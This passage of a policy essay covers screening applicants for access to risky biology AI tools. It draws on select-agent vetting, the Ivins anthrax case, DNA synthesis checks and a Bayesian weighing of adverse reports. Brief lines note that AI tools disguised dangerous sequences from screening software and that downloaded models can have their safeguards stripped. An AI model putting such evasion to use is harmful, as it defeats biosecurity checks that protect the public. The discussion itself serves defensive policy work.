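Anyone refused must be told promptly and can ask for a review. During the review, officials may consider evidence without showing it to the applicant, but only to the extent that disclosure could compromise national security or a law enforcement investigation. If the case goes to court, the judge can also read the secret documents and, if the applicant needs to answer part of them, can let the government delete the sensitive details or substitute a summary. These grounds for secrecy are narrower than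 the ones AI developers rely on. Wanting to protect a detection method, or having promised a competitor confidentiality, would not be enough by itself.

By January 2005, 20 of the 72 had appealed, and the FBI had reversed its decision in six cases. Applicants bore the burden of proof but could appeal any number of times, and at least one won after losing an earlier appeal.

Joseph Poett's case shows that a refusal on suspicion can go badly even when the evidence isn't very secret. Poett was a chemist at a Department of Agriculture food safety laboratory. In 1992 he had written to the British ambassador, saying he regretted his part in the Irish Northern Aid Committee (NORAID), which the US government regarded as an organisation engaged in terrorism or violence. He feared money he had helped to raise had "fallen into the wrong hands", and offered to help end the fighting peacefully. In 2006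 Poett applied for access to select agents, and the CDC refused him.

The notice Poett received wrongly called him a restricted person because the FBI had mixed up the two lists. The FBI had also left the word "knowing" out of its description of the suspicion category, so it was unclear whether anyone suspected Poett of knowing what NORAID did. He had to guess which organisation the government had in mind, and he guessed correctly. When he appealed, the FBI replied that he had not shown an error about his "conviction status", although the case against him concerned NORAID, not a conviction. In November 2007 a CDC official conceded that Poett was not a restricted person but refused him again, this time as a suspected one. In *Poett v. United States of America* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia could not tell from the file which legal test the FBI had applied, so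 it sent the case back for a better explanation.

The confusion mattered because officials must refuse a restricted person but can choose to admit a suspected one. An official who thinks the law requires refusal has no reason to ask whether a letter of regret from 14 years ago means a food chemist is dangerous.

Poett could at least argue his case, because he remembered NORAID and could guess that it was the organisation in question. An applicant whom an informant had confused with someone else would have had no basis for a guess. Perhaps the FBI withheld the organisation's name to avoid revealing how it had obtained a letter to an embassy. If so, the secrecy did not last, because the published judgment quotes the letter in full.

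### Judging character

Some employers go beyond checking whether a worker appears on a list and run a personnel reliability programme, which continually assesses whether someone is trustworthy and stable enough to work with dangerous material. The US government first developed these programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons. They can include interviews with referees, reviews of medical records, credit checks, and psychological, drug and lie detector tests. Staff must usually report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and supervisors watch for changes in behaviour.

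Adverse information can be defined very broadly in such a programme. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, which describes how a university might run one, advises staff to look out for depression and high stress as well as aggression and suspicious behaviour. Depression and high stress are common among researchers, particularly when a grant deadline is near.

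The case for looking this closely is that screening has let through people who later did serious harm. In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. The FBI believes the anthrax letters were sent by someone who had also passed screening.

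### What screeners missed about Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins studied anthrax at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had prepared and posted the anthrax letters alone. He died of an overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him. The following year, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised a panel of outside experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study his sealed medical records. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the judge wanted to learn how the country could better defend itself against such attacks.

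CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues In Anthrax Case* describes the findings that the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel published in March 2011. About a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980, Ivins had seen a psychiatrist, one of several to whom he revealed a dangerous side. He later named her on disclosure forms and signed several waivers of his medical privacy, but the investigators who screened him never spoke to her or read her records. Ivins also left his psychiatric history off his yearly medical forms, and nobody noticed the omission.

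His colleagues also failed to report warning signs. Many of them saw him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory, and he once came in with a black eye from a drunken fall. The Army had given him a security clearance in 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He could work with the strain of anthrax used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

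The panel concluded that Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance in 1980, and so from working with anthrax, if anyone had known about it. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) quotes the panel's finding that the information was "readily available" and "accessible to personnel had it been pursued".

The fixed list would probably not have stopped Ivins, because seeing a psychiatrist is not one of the bars. He also kept his access for about four years after the FBI's check became compulsory. The government had refused to exempt Defense Department staff who already held clearances, so he presumably passed the check.

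This story calls for caution because no court ever tested the case against Ivins. The FBI had traced the spores in the letters to a flask in his charge, but in 2011 the National Research Council found that this link was "not as conclusive" as the Justice Department had stated. The spores in the letters and the flask shared several mutations, but investigators had not rigorously explored whether the same mutations could have arisen independently. The council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not review the rest of the FBI's evidence and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty.

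The FBI had also suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators ruled him out. While that suspicion lasted, an adjudicator who relied on the FBI's view would have had grounds to refuse him access to anthrax.

The panel wasn't entirely detached either, since its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI during the investigation. The panel also knew whose file it was reading. Signs of danger are much easier to find in the records of a man the FBI has named as a murderer than in several thousand files, some of which will contain similar entries about people who never hurt anyone.

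These objections weaken the claim that better screening would have prevented the attacks, since that is true only if Ivins was responsible. They do much less to weaken the finding that the screening itself failed. Regardless of who posted the letters, investigators had a psychiatrist's name and permission to call her, and they failed to do so.

### Why the NSABB advised against a national programme

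The anthrax case led to calls for every laboratory with select agents to run a reliability programme. In May 2009 the NSABB judged this "unnecessary at this time", mainly because it found little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous people. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that identifying malicious intent was close to impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Security clearance investigations look for debts or affairs that might expose someone to blackmail, but the board saw no reliable way to measure risk from these.

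The board also thought that a national programme could do harm. Talented young scientists with other options might avoid the field, and some of the research might move abroad. Those who stayed could become isolated from other scientists, which might make an insider attack more likely. The security gained would be limited, because someone could collect most of these pathogens from nature.

Instead the board recommended improving the FBI's check, for example by making permanent a new practice of comparing approved names with a terrorism watchlist about every six months. It also wanted laboratory leaders to know their staff and encourage people to report worrying behaviour. It asked for protection against frivolous or retaliatory reports, and for a clear way for students to report senior scientists. The more recent *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* similarly combines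 anonymous reporting channels, due-process safeguards and protection against discriminatory profiling.

The NSABB and the Ivins panel disagree less than they seem to. The board doubted that psychological screening would find dangerous insiders, and two years later the panel decided that a psychiatric history should have kept one out. The board had not received a briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax case, so it may have underestimated what was in the files. But it was arguing against testing everybody in the hope that something would turn up, while much of the panel's criticism was that investigators had ignored a specific lead about one man. The panel also offered no way to spot such people in a crowd. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

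Given both findings, AI developers have little reason to give every applicant a personality test or a credit check. They should follow up when an application or a report contains a specific lead, such as a former employer's name next to an unexplained departure. Following up is much cheaper than running a reliability programme, and a phone call may clear the applicant.

### How DNA companies check their customers

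A laboratory can email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the matching DNA by post. This saves researchers much work, but it could also give someone parts of a virus they could not get any other way. Companies therefore check both the order and the customer.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes best practices in the DNA synthesis industry, where the level of checking depends on the order. If a sequence doesn't resemble a pathogen or toxin, the company checks that the buyer has a link to some institution. If it does, the company checks the buyer's identity more thoroughly, looks for ties to the scientific community and asks about the project. It often also asks for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Staff ultimately have to make a good-faith judgement.

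This approach sensibly limits case-by-case judgement to the few orders that could do damage. Most customers order harmless sequences and never have to explain themselves, which leaves the company more time to examine the rest. The approach also relies less on predicting character than a reliability programme does, because the company asks whether the buyer has a good reason to want the sequence.

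However, sequence checks can fail. Researchers at Microsoft tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software, and they judged some of the resulting data and tools risky enough to restrict access to them. If a disguised order looks harmless, the company will also apply its lightest customer check.

A buyer refused by one company can also take the same order to another, which won't know about the refusal unless the first company shares it. But if the first company warns the others, the whole industry may refuse an honest buyer who only failed to produce a biosafety officer's signature in time. The warning therefore needs to include the reason for the refusal, as does a note that someone lost access to an AI model.

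### Two proposals for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers AI tools that biologists use to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. The amount of checking depends on how dangerous the tool is and how the user accesses it. Users who download the whole model can strip out its safeguards and pass it on, so they face a stricter check than users who reach it through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

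| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

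The suggested checks start with the user's email address and affiliation. For riskier access, the developer checks identity documents, publications or conference talks, and whether the user has completed safety training, if a course exists. For the full version of a high-risk tool, it also checks funding documents and contacts someone else at the institution who knows about the project.

All of these checks look for evidence in the applicant's favour. A published virologist with a grant would pass them all, even if another developer had banned that person for trying to make a virus more dangerous. The call to the institution is meant to confirm the project, so it would reveal a concern only by luck. The framework relies more on monitoring after approval, when the developer can log suspicious use of the API and follow it up or block the output. A few of the people consulted for it raised the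 possibility of linking this monitoring with law enforcement. Each developer therefore starts with no adverse history and builds its own, which protects newcomers from rumours but also gives a dangerous applicant a fresh start with every tool.

Researchers without an institution do fairly well under the framework, at least at the lower levels. They can show membership of a relevant group instead of a university email address, and offer a reasonable explanation if they have no publications. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated check, to assess what applicants submit. At the top level, however, an independent researcher has no institutional support to show and perhaps no colleague for the developer to call.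 The API helps because it lets someone use a high-risk tool without passing the project check.

All this takes staff. Many developers are academic laboratories, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that some developers would struggle to keep up even the simpler checks. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia adds that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their models openly but mostly give no credit for managing access.

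*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving research institutions much of this work. Its three layers are modelled on the checks banks use against money laundering. First, institutions vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. Second, software compares the tool's outputs with known dangerous sequences. Third, the developer monitors each user for behaviour that doesn't match the research they declared. The paper argues that this could start immediately, without new laws, because the institutions already exist.

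Under this design, the institution is mainly responsible for examining an applicant's past. This has advantages, since a university can ask a researcher about a complaint face to face, talk to the people involved and keep the details away from an AI company. But the developer then depends on vetting it cannot see. Ivins's institution had more information about him than any outsider, yet it missed the warning signs for decades. An institution may also want the tool so much that it doesn't investigate carefully. Sometimes the institution is itself the reason for concern, as with the military and state-linked laboratories in Anthropic's biology cases, which would have been willing to vouch for their scientists.

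The US government was reluctant to rely even on its own vouching. In 2003 the Defense Department asked it to exempt 400 employees from the FBI's laboratory check because they already held security clearances. The government refused, saying the law allowed no exemption. The Inspector General later found that the FBI's check covered several databases that clearance investigations did not routinely search.

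A researcher with no institution has nobody to vouch for them, as the first layer of *Know Your Scientist* requires. A developer that adopted the scheme would have to find another route for independent researchers or turn them away, however good their record. The monitoring layer would also produce new adverse reports. For example, a user who declared an interest in influenza might start asking about anthrax because the declaration was false or because they have a new collaborator, and the developer would have to find out which.

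### Which grounds should be automatic

A developer can use different designs for different kinds of evidence. An automatic bar suits a fact that an outside body has established and that the applicant can look up, such as a recent conviction for breaking into computers. The developer should publish these bars and give each one an end date, which Congress failed to do for old convictions.

An institution's word is good evidence of an applicant's affiliation and purpose. On adverse history, the developer should ask what the institution checked and when, and whether anyone has complained about the applicant, instead of accepting a general assurance. Independent applicants can provide references to answer the same questions. For a security researcher without an employer, these may be clients, co-authors, or software maintainers who have received the researcher's bug reports.

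Confidential reports are a poor basis for automatic bars, because the applicant has no chance to correct them. Congress gave officials discretion over suspected people, and developers should give their adjudicators the same discretion. Poett's case suggests that developers should also require adjudicators to record which kind of ground they are using and why a lower tier of access would not be enough.

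If a developer automatically refused anyone whom another AI company had reported for writing ransomware, it would reject a security tester who wrote it for a client's drill, and the adjudicator would have no reason to ask about the drill. If such a report could justify refusal but didn't require it, the adjudicator could call the client first. The client might confirm the tester's story, deny it or never call back, and the adjudicator would then have to decide how much the report should still count.

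## Working out how much a negative report should count

One phone call might settle the ransomware complaint. Other reports are harder to check, and an adjudicator who can't find out whether one is true still has to decide. To do so, they need to estimate how likely the applicant is to be dangerous, given the report, and how high that probability must be before refusal does less harm than admission.

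Suppose a virologist with good credentials and a sensible project applies for access to a biology model with relaxed filters. Then another developer reports, in confidence, that it has banned an account for dangerous work on viruses, and that a payment card linked to the virologist funded the account. The developer won't let anyone mention the card to the virologist, because that would reveal how it connects accounts. The virologist may have run the account, but it's also possible that a thief had the card number or that the whole laboratory pays for software with one card.

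The numbers in this example are invented. The developer has 5,000 applicants, 5 of whom are dangerous. Reports like the one about the card turn up for 60% of dangerous applicants and 1% of honest ones.

### From a report to a probability

The simplest method is to count people. Such reports turn up for 3 of the 5 dangerous applicants and for 1% of the 4,995 honest ones, or about 50 people. The adjudicator therefore has about 53 flagged applicants, 3 of them dangerous, and cannot tell from the reports which 3. The chance that the virologist is dangerous is 3 in 53, or about 5.7%.

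Of the applicants who have such a report against them, 94% are honest, even though only 1% of honest applicants attract one. An adjudicator who confused these two percentages would think the virologist was 99% likely to be dangerous, when the correct figure is about 6%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates it with blood from a crime scene that would match 5% of unrelated people. A juror might conclude that a defendant who matches is 95% likely to have left the blood, but if the chance was only 1% before the test, the correct figure is about 17%.

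Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the head count and copes better with further evidence. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an applicant is dangerous before the report arrives. They come from the base rate, the share of all applicants who are dangerous. With 5 dangerous applicants and 4,995 honest ones, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the prior odds are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a report appears for dangerous applicants than for honest ones, which here is 60% divided by 1%, or 60. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 60 to 999, which is a probability of 60 out of 1,059, or again 5.7%.

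The likelihood ratio, not the final probability, measures the strength of the report. Someone who confuses the two can dismiss a good report. The report on the virologist raised the chance of danger from 0.1% to 5.7%, but the virologist's lawyer might still argue that it is worthless because the chance of innocence is 94%.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often reports like this turn up for dangerous applicants as well as for harmless ones. If the rate were 1% for both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the report would not be evidence of danger, however rare such reports were. Developers that send warnings may know roughly how many attackers their software catches but have little idea how many innocent customers it flags. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well AI models spot disloyal employees in simulated company records, shows how much the false positive rate can vary. Two older models,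 DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, tied on the main accuracy score, but DeepSeek's false positive rate was 2.1% and Llama's was 81.3%. Even if Llama had caught every culprit, its warnings would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

The absence of a report is also weak evidence. Two of the five dangerous applicants have no report, and neither do 4,945 honest ones. A clean file lowers the chance that an applicant is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.04%.

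### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The same arithmetic applied when American security agencies screened their staff with polygraphs, or lie detectors, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether this screening could find spies, particularly at Department of Energy laboratories.

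To show the difficulty, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, the same base rate as in the virologist's case. It gave its hypothetical test an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and considered this better than any real polygraph could manage in screening. Examiners can set the test strictly, so that even a mild reaction counts as a failure, or leniently.

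| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the strict setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. On the lenient setting, a failure is stronger evidence, since about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but most of the spies pass and keep their jobs. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the agency would need a better test to reduce both.

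These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 5 for failing the strict test and about 51 for failing the lenient one. The invented numbers for the report about the virologist's card give a ratio of 60, which is higher than either, and most workplace tips are unlikely to be that strong.

Raising the base rate can reduce false alarms much more than improving the test. In the National Research Council's calculations for a strict setting, raising the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of false alarms per spy from 741 to 208. Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 then cuts it to about 2. A polygraph can therefore be of some use to detectives but very little to a personnel office. In another of the Council's examples, a test with an index of 0.80 catches half of all liars. A suspect who was already 50% likely to be guilty is 81% likely to be guilty after failing it. An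 employee who fails the same test in routine screening has a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

The council was just as worried about people who pass. It found that many officials believed a pass "cleared" an employee. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, could have taken three such tests in 15 years of spying, and would probably have kept passing long enough to do serious damage.

The council advised using a failed polygraph test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. At the Department of Energy, further investigation almost always cleared people who had failed, except those who had confessed to something during the test. The department stopped using polygraphs for general screening in October 2006 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the later research and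 found that its quality had hardly improved and that the council's main conclusions still stood.

Taken literally, this advice would stop a developer from ever refusing an applicant because of one unresolved report. There are two reasons not to go quite that far. First, the council thought mistakes usually do less harm when an agency is hiring than when it is screening existing staff, because an applicant has not yet built a career on the job. Similarly, a virologist who is refused access to a model loses less than one who is cut off halfway through a project that depends on it. Second, the polygraph screened everyone, including thousands of people nobody suspected, whereas the card report at least concerns something that somebody did.

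Following up is also more practical for a developer. The council knew of no more accurate test that could separate the spies from the loyal employees who had failed. A developer with 53 flagged applicants can often ask a bank, a laboratory or the other developer for more information, and 53 enquiries are manageable.

### Two reports, or one report twice

Suppose a third developer reports the virologist for something it saw on its own system. If this report is as strong as the first and independent of it, the adjudicator multiplies the odds by 60 again. They rise from 60:999 to 3,600:999, a probability of about 78%. The two reports make a strong case together, though neither was convincing alone, because very few honest applicants would attract two such reports by chance.

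The calculation depends heavily on the reports being independent, meaning that among honest applicants, those with the first report are no more likely than the others to receive the second, and the same is true among dangerous applicants. If the third developer only repeated what the second developer told it, its report would have arrived whether or not the virologist was honest. That report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 5.7%.

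Circular reporting happens when one claim arrives through several sources and so looks confirmed, as when a government agency passes on a warning it got from a developer. These messages contain only one observation, however many an adjudicator receives. The CIA once had to retract more than 100 intelligence reports because they relied on a single Iraqi informant, known as Curveball.

Confidentiality makes it harder to notice when several reports repeat the same claim, since each organisation may have removed the claim's origin and reworded the rest. The record for each report therefore needs to show who first observed the conduct. Adjudicators shouldn't rely on intuition to tell repeated reports from independent ones. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several texts drew on one source as when the texts had separate sources.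 Other studies have had mixed results, so the mistake may not be universal.

Reports can also overlap when neither developer has copied the other. Two developers might each notice the virologist's card on an account they had banned. A thief using the card would probably use it in both places. Suppose half of the honest applicants with one such report would get a second for the same reason. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2, and the probability rises only from 5.7% to 6.7%.

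A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a trial that involved this error. A paediatrician testified that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared that to get 1 in 73 million for two. This is valid only if the deaths were independent, but a family may have a genetic or environmental risk that affects both children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the court also had to compare the chance of two cot deaths with the chance of a mother murdering two of her children, which is extremely rare as well. An appeal court eventually overturned the conviction.

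### How likely is too likely

Whether 5.7% is enough for a refusal depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the applicant is dangerous, H the harm of admitting a dangerous applicant, and B the harm of refusing an honest one. Admission is a mistake only if the applicant is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × H. Refusal is a mistake only if the applicant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. The developer does better to refuse when

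p × H > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B, and therefore

p > B / (B + H)

If admitting a dangerous virologist would be 100 times as bad as refusing an honest one, the threshold for refusal is 1 in 101, or about 1%, and the card report justifies refusal. If it would be 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the developer should admit the virologist. The decision changes when admitting a dangerous virologist would be about 17 times as bad as refusing an honest one.

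The idea comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, used it to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Doctors have not adopted it widely. According to Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, one reason is that the calculated thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do. The formula may leave something out, or the doctors' practice may be poor. Adjudicators will face the same doubt whenever a calculated result conflicts with their instincts.

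The hardest part is estimating H and B. For the virologist, B includes the delay to the research and any harm to patients who would have benefited from it. B is larger for people who have no good substitute for the model. H covers only the harm that access would add, so it is smaller if another company sells a similar model without vetting.

H should also be an average over dangerous applicants, not the worst that any of them could do. The National Research Council found the harm done by an undetected spy the hardest thing to estimate, because it ranges from almost none to an enormous amount. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were junior people who needed money and naively tried to sell some secrets. Many would-be bioterrorists may be incompetent too, though a single success could do enough harm to dominate the average.

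The estimate of harm, H, has to match the definition of "dangerous". If the word means anyone who would try to misuse the model, five applicants in 5,000 might qualify, but H has to be adjusted because most attempts would fail. If it means someone who would actually start an epidemic, H is vast and the base rate is much lower than 1 in 1,000. An adjudicator who combines the base rate from the first definition with the harm from the second will refuse far too many people. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a related mistake in medicine, where a doctor can count the same outcome twice, in the definition of a disease and in the harm it does.

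### Refusal without guilt

As H grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If admitting a dangerous virologist were 500 times as bad as refusing an honest one, a 0.2% chance that an applicant was dangerous would be enough to justify refusal. A rumour only about twice as common among dangerous applicants as among honest ones would raise the chance to that level, and a developer that acted on such rumours would turn away roughly 500 honest people for each dangerous one. That could be right, but under the formula nobody has to show that the applicant did something wrong.

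Philosophers have long argued about a milder version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which one stood aside. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel a court should not convict on that basis. Refusing a virologist access on a 5.7% probability, let alone 0.2%, looks much worse.

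The usual defence is that a refusal is not a conviction. The virologist keeps their liberty and their job, and the people whom an engineered virus might kill have a claim to protection too. This is a good defence as long as nobody treats the refusal as a finding of guilt. The adjudicator should record that the applicant was probably honest but the potential harm was too great, because a developer who later reads "refused as dangerous" in the file may treat a 5.7% suspicion as an established fact.

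There is also a limit to how large a developer can claim H is. With these numbers, an applicant with a clean file has a 0.04% chance of being dangerous. If H were more than about 2,500 times B, the threshold would fall below that chance, and the developer would have to refuse everybody. A company that calls the possible harm incalculable and refuses people on the strength of any rumour should explain why it runs an access programme.

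### Supervised access and lower tiers

So far we have assumed that the adjudicator can only grant full access or refuse it. A developer can often offer a third option, such as a lower tier of access, or full access with a person checking sensitive requests before the model answers. This reduces the damage that a dangerous applicant can do, and an honest applicant loses some time and privacy instead of the whole benefit of access.

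Suppose that supervision prevents 90% of the harm and costs an honest applicant a fifth as much as refusal would. Setting B at 1, the expected costs for the virologist, at 5.7%, are:

| Decision | If H is 100 | If H is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| Supervised access | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Supervision has the lowest expected loss in both columns. Two adjudicators whose estimates of the stakes differ tenfold can therefore agree on it, even if, without that option, one would refuse the virologist and the other would admit them. With H at 100, supervision is the best choice for any probability between about 0.2% and 7.4%. Below that range the developer should give full access. Above it, as after two independent reports, the developer should refuse. Pauker and Kassirer's doctors also had a middle range, in which they ordered another test before deciding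 whether to treat.

The result depends on supervision working. With H at 100, supervision has to prevent at least 87% of the harm to be better than refusal. A reviewer who reads each sensitive request before it is answered might achieve that, but one who reads the logs the next morning might not, because a dangerous virologist would already have the answer. If the project depends on the questions that a lower tier blocks, the virologist also loses nearly as much as from a refusal.

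### Reports that the applicant has not answered

Suppose the other developer relents and lets the adjudicator ask about the card. Suppose also that nine in ten honest applicants can give a convincing explanation, such as a bank's letter about a stolen card, and that one in ten dangerous applicants can too. Of the 53 flagged applicants, about 45 honest ones and an average of 0.3 dangerous ones would clear themselves, so the chance that someone in this group is dangerous is about 0.7%. About 5 honest and 2.7 dangerous applicants would be unable to explain the card, so the chance for someone in that group is 35%.

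Once an applicant has answered, the developer's decision is the same whether H is 100 times B or 10 times B. It should admit an applicant at 0.7% and refuse one at 35%. If the developer doesn't ask the question, all 53 people stay at 5.7%, including 45 honest ones who could have cleared themselves in an afternoon.

If nobody has asked the virologist about the card, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 5.7%. An adjudicator who finds no explanation in the file may mistakenly treat the virologist as having failed to give one, which would put the probability at 35%.

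The likelihood ratio is also probably too high. The other developer formed its view from its own logs, and nobody with a reason to disagree has looked for mistakes. Evidence tends to be less reliable outside the conditions in which its supporters tested it. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 for polygraphs in laboratory studies, and concluded that the published research most likely overstated how well they work in the field. If unanswered card reports turn up for 3% of honest applicants rather than 1%, the probability that the virologist is dangerous falls to 2%.

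Some legal scholars accordingly lower the probability of guilt or liability whenever the evidence is one-sided or incomplete. How far to lower it is a matter of judgement, but the discount should be larger when someone could easily have filled the gap and chose not to. A developer should apply the discount only once. If it found the 1% figure by following up a large sample of its own unanswered reports, that figure already reflects their unreliability.

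Some evidence, however, is strong enough to rely on even without the applicant's answer. In an American paternity case, a genetic test matched the defendant and would have matched only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men. Even if the chance that he was the father had been just 1% beforehand, the match would have raised it to about 92%, and nothing he was likely to say would have changed that much. A report about an applicant could be as strong. For example, the banned account might belong to someone who had passed an identity check with the virologist's passport and a live selfie. If such a match turned up for 60% of dangerous applicants but only 1 in 100,000 honest ones, the virologist would be about 98% likely to be dangerous. It would be unreasonable to ignore the match just because the virologist had not replied to it.

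The reply is sound, but it applies to fewer reports than it seems to. Forensic scientists distinguish between where a trace came from, what the person did and whether they committed a crime, and a DNA match bears directly only on the first of these. The passport match likewise shows whose account it was, but it might leave open whether the virologist typed the requests and what they were for. In the ransomware case, the logs were accurate and the tester had written every word, but he or she was working for a client. An applicant's answer is most useful on the question of purpose, where the records are weakest. The figure of 1 in 73 million in Sally Clark's trial was wrong, though it must also have seemed too strong to need an answer.

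An adjudicator can therefore give an unanswered report nearly full weight when it directly settles the disputed question and someone has looked for ordinary innocent explanations. The card report doesn't settle the disputed question, and nobody has looked for innocent explanations for what it describes.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The developer in the example knew that exactly five of its applicants were dangerous, which no real developer knows. The National Research Council wrote that base rates in screening are "never known", though one can set rough bounds. For spies, it suggested adding known cases to an estimate of the unknown ones and dividing by the number of people with access to secrets. Access programmes are too new to have much of a record, and a developer most needs to count the applicants whom nobody catches.

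The sensible response is to try several base rates and see whether the decision changes. With the likelihood ratio still at 60:

| Share of applicants who are dangerous | Probability after one report | Probability after two independent reports | One report, H = 100 × B | One report, H = 10 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 26% | Admit | Admit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | 78% | Refuse | Admit |
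| 1 in 100 | 38% | 97% | Refuse | Refuse |

One report can justify either granting or refusing access, depending on the base rate, which nobody has measured. Two independent reports justify refusal in every row of the table, at either level of harm. The adjudicator can therefore be confident in refusing on two reports, but should say openly that a decision based on one depends on a guess about the base rate.

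The National Research Council advised against a formal cost-benefit analysis of polygraph screening because too many of the inputs had a weak scientific basis and reasonable people could disagree about how to weigh morale at the laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. But it also set out the case for attempting one. Without such an analysis, the specialists making the choice may keep old policies out of inertia and develop too much faith in their own methods.

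Adjudicators probably shouldn't put a precise probability in anyone's file, because a figure like 5.7% looks far more scientific than it is. The method is more useful for the questions it raises: how often an honest applicant would attract this report, whether the second report came from a separate observation, and how much worse it would be to wrongly grant access than to wrongly refuse it, or the reverse. An adjudicator who can't even roughly estimate how often honest applicants would attract the report has no basis for calling it strong.

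The adjudicator must also choose which group's base rate to use. Dangerous applicants may be rarer among virologists with long publication records than among applicants in general, and more common among people who opened their accounts last week. The virologist may have both a long publication record and a week-old account. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. The adjudicator can only learn more about this virologist, by reading the card report alongside everything else in the file.

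## Judging the whole record: what security clearances teach

American officials have decades of experience weighing a damaging report alongside everything else in a person's file when deciding who may see classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these cases for the Defense Department and investigates applicants for many other agencies. DCSA (2025) reported about 722,800 completed adjudications in one year, including decisions on whether people were fit for government work.

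Clearance applicants can read the grounds for refusal in advance, along with the explanations officials will accept. Many can also argue their case before a judge. In return, any remaining doubt counts against them.

### The form and the investigation

An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about homes, jobs, foreign relatives, arrests, debts, drug use and much else. Lying on it is a federal crime, as HonestMOS's *Security Clearance Adjudicative Guidelines* warns. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then reads the results.

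The investigation matters because applicants leave things out. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* describes a 2017 letter to Congress about 486 employees of defence contractors who had been denied clearances. The government had given 165 of them interim clearances while it investigated. The full investigation found that 151 of those 165 had an existing problem that they had not disclosed and that the first checks had missed.

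This work is slow. Czyz told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* (2026) that even the fastest 90% of new Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The process has since sped up. Investigations for high-risk positions averaged 82 days in the spring of 2026, not counting the time to reach a decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

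### Thirteen guidelines and how to answer them

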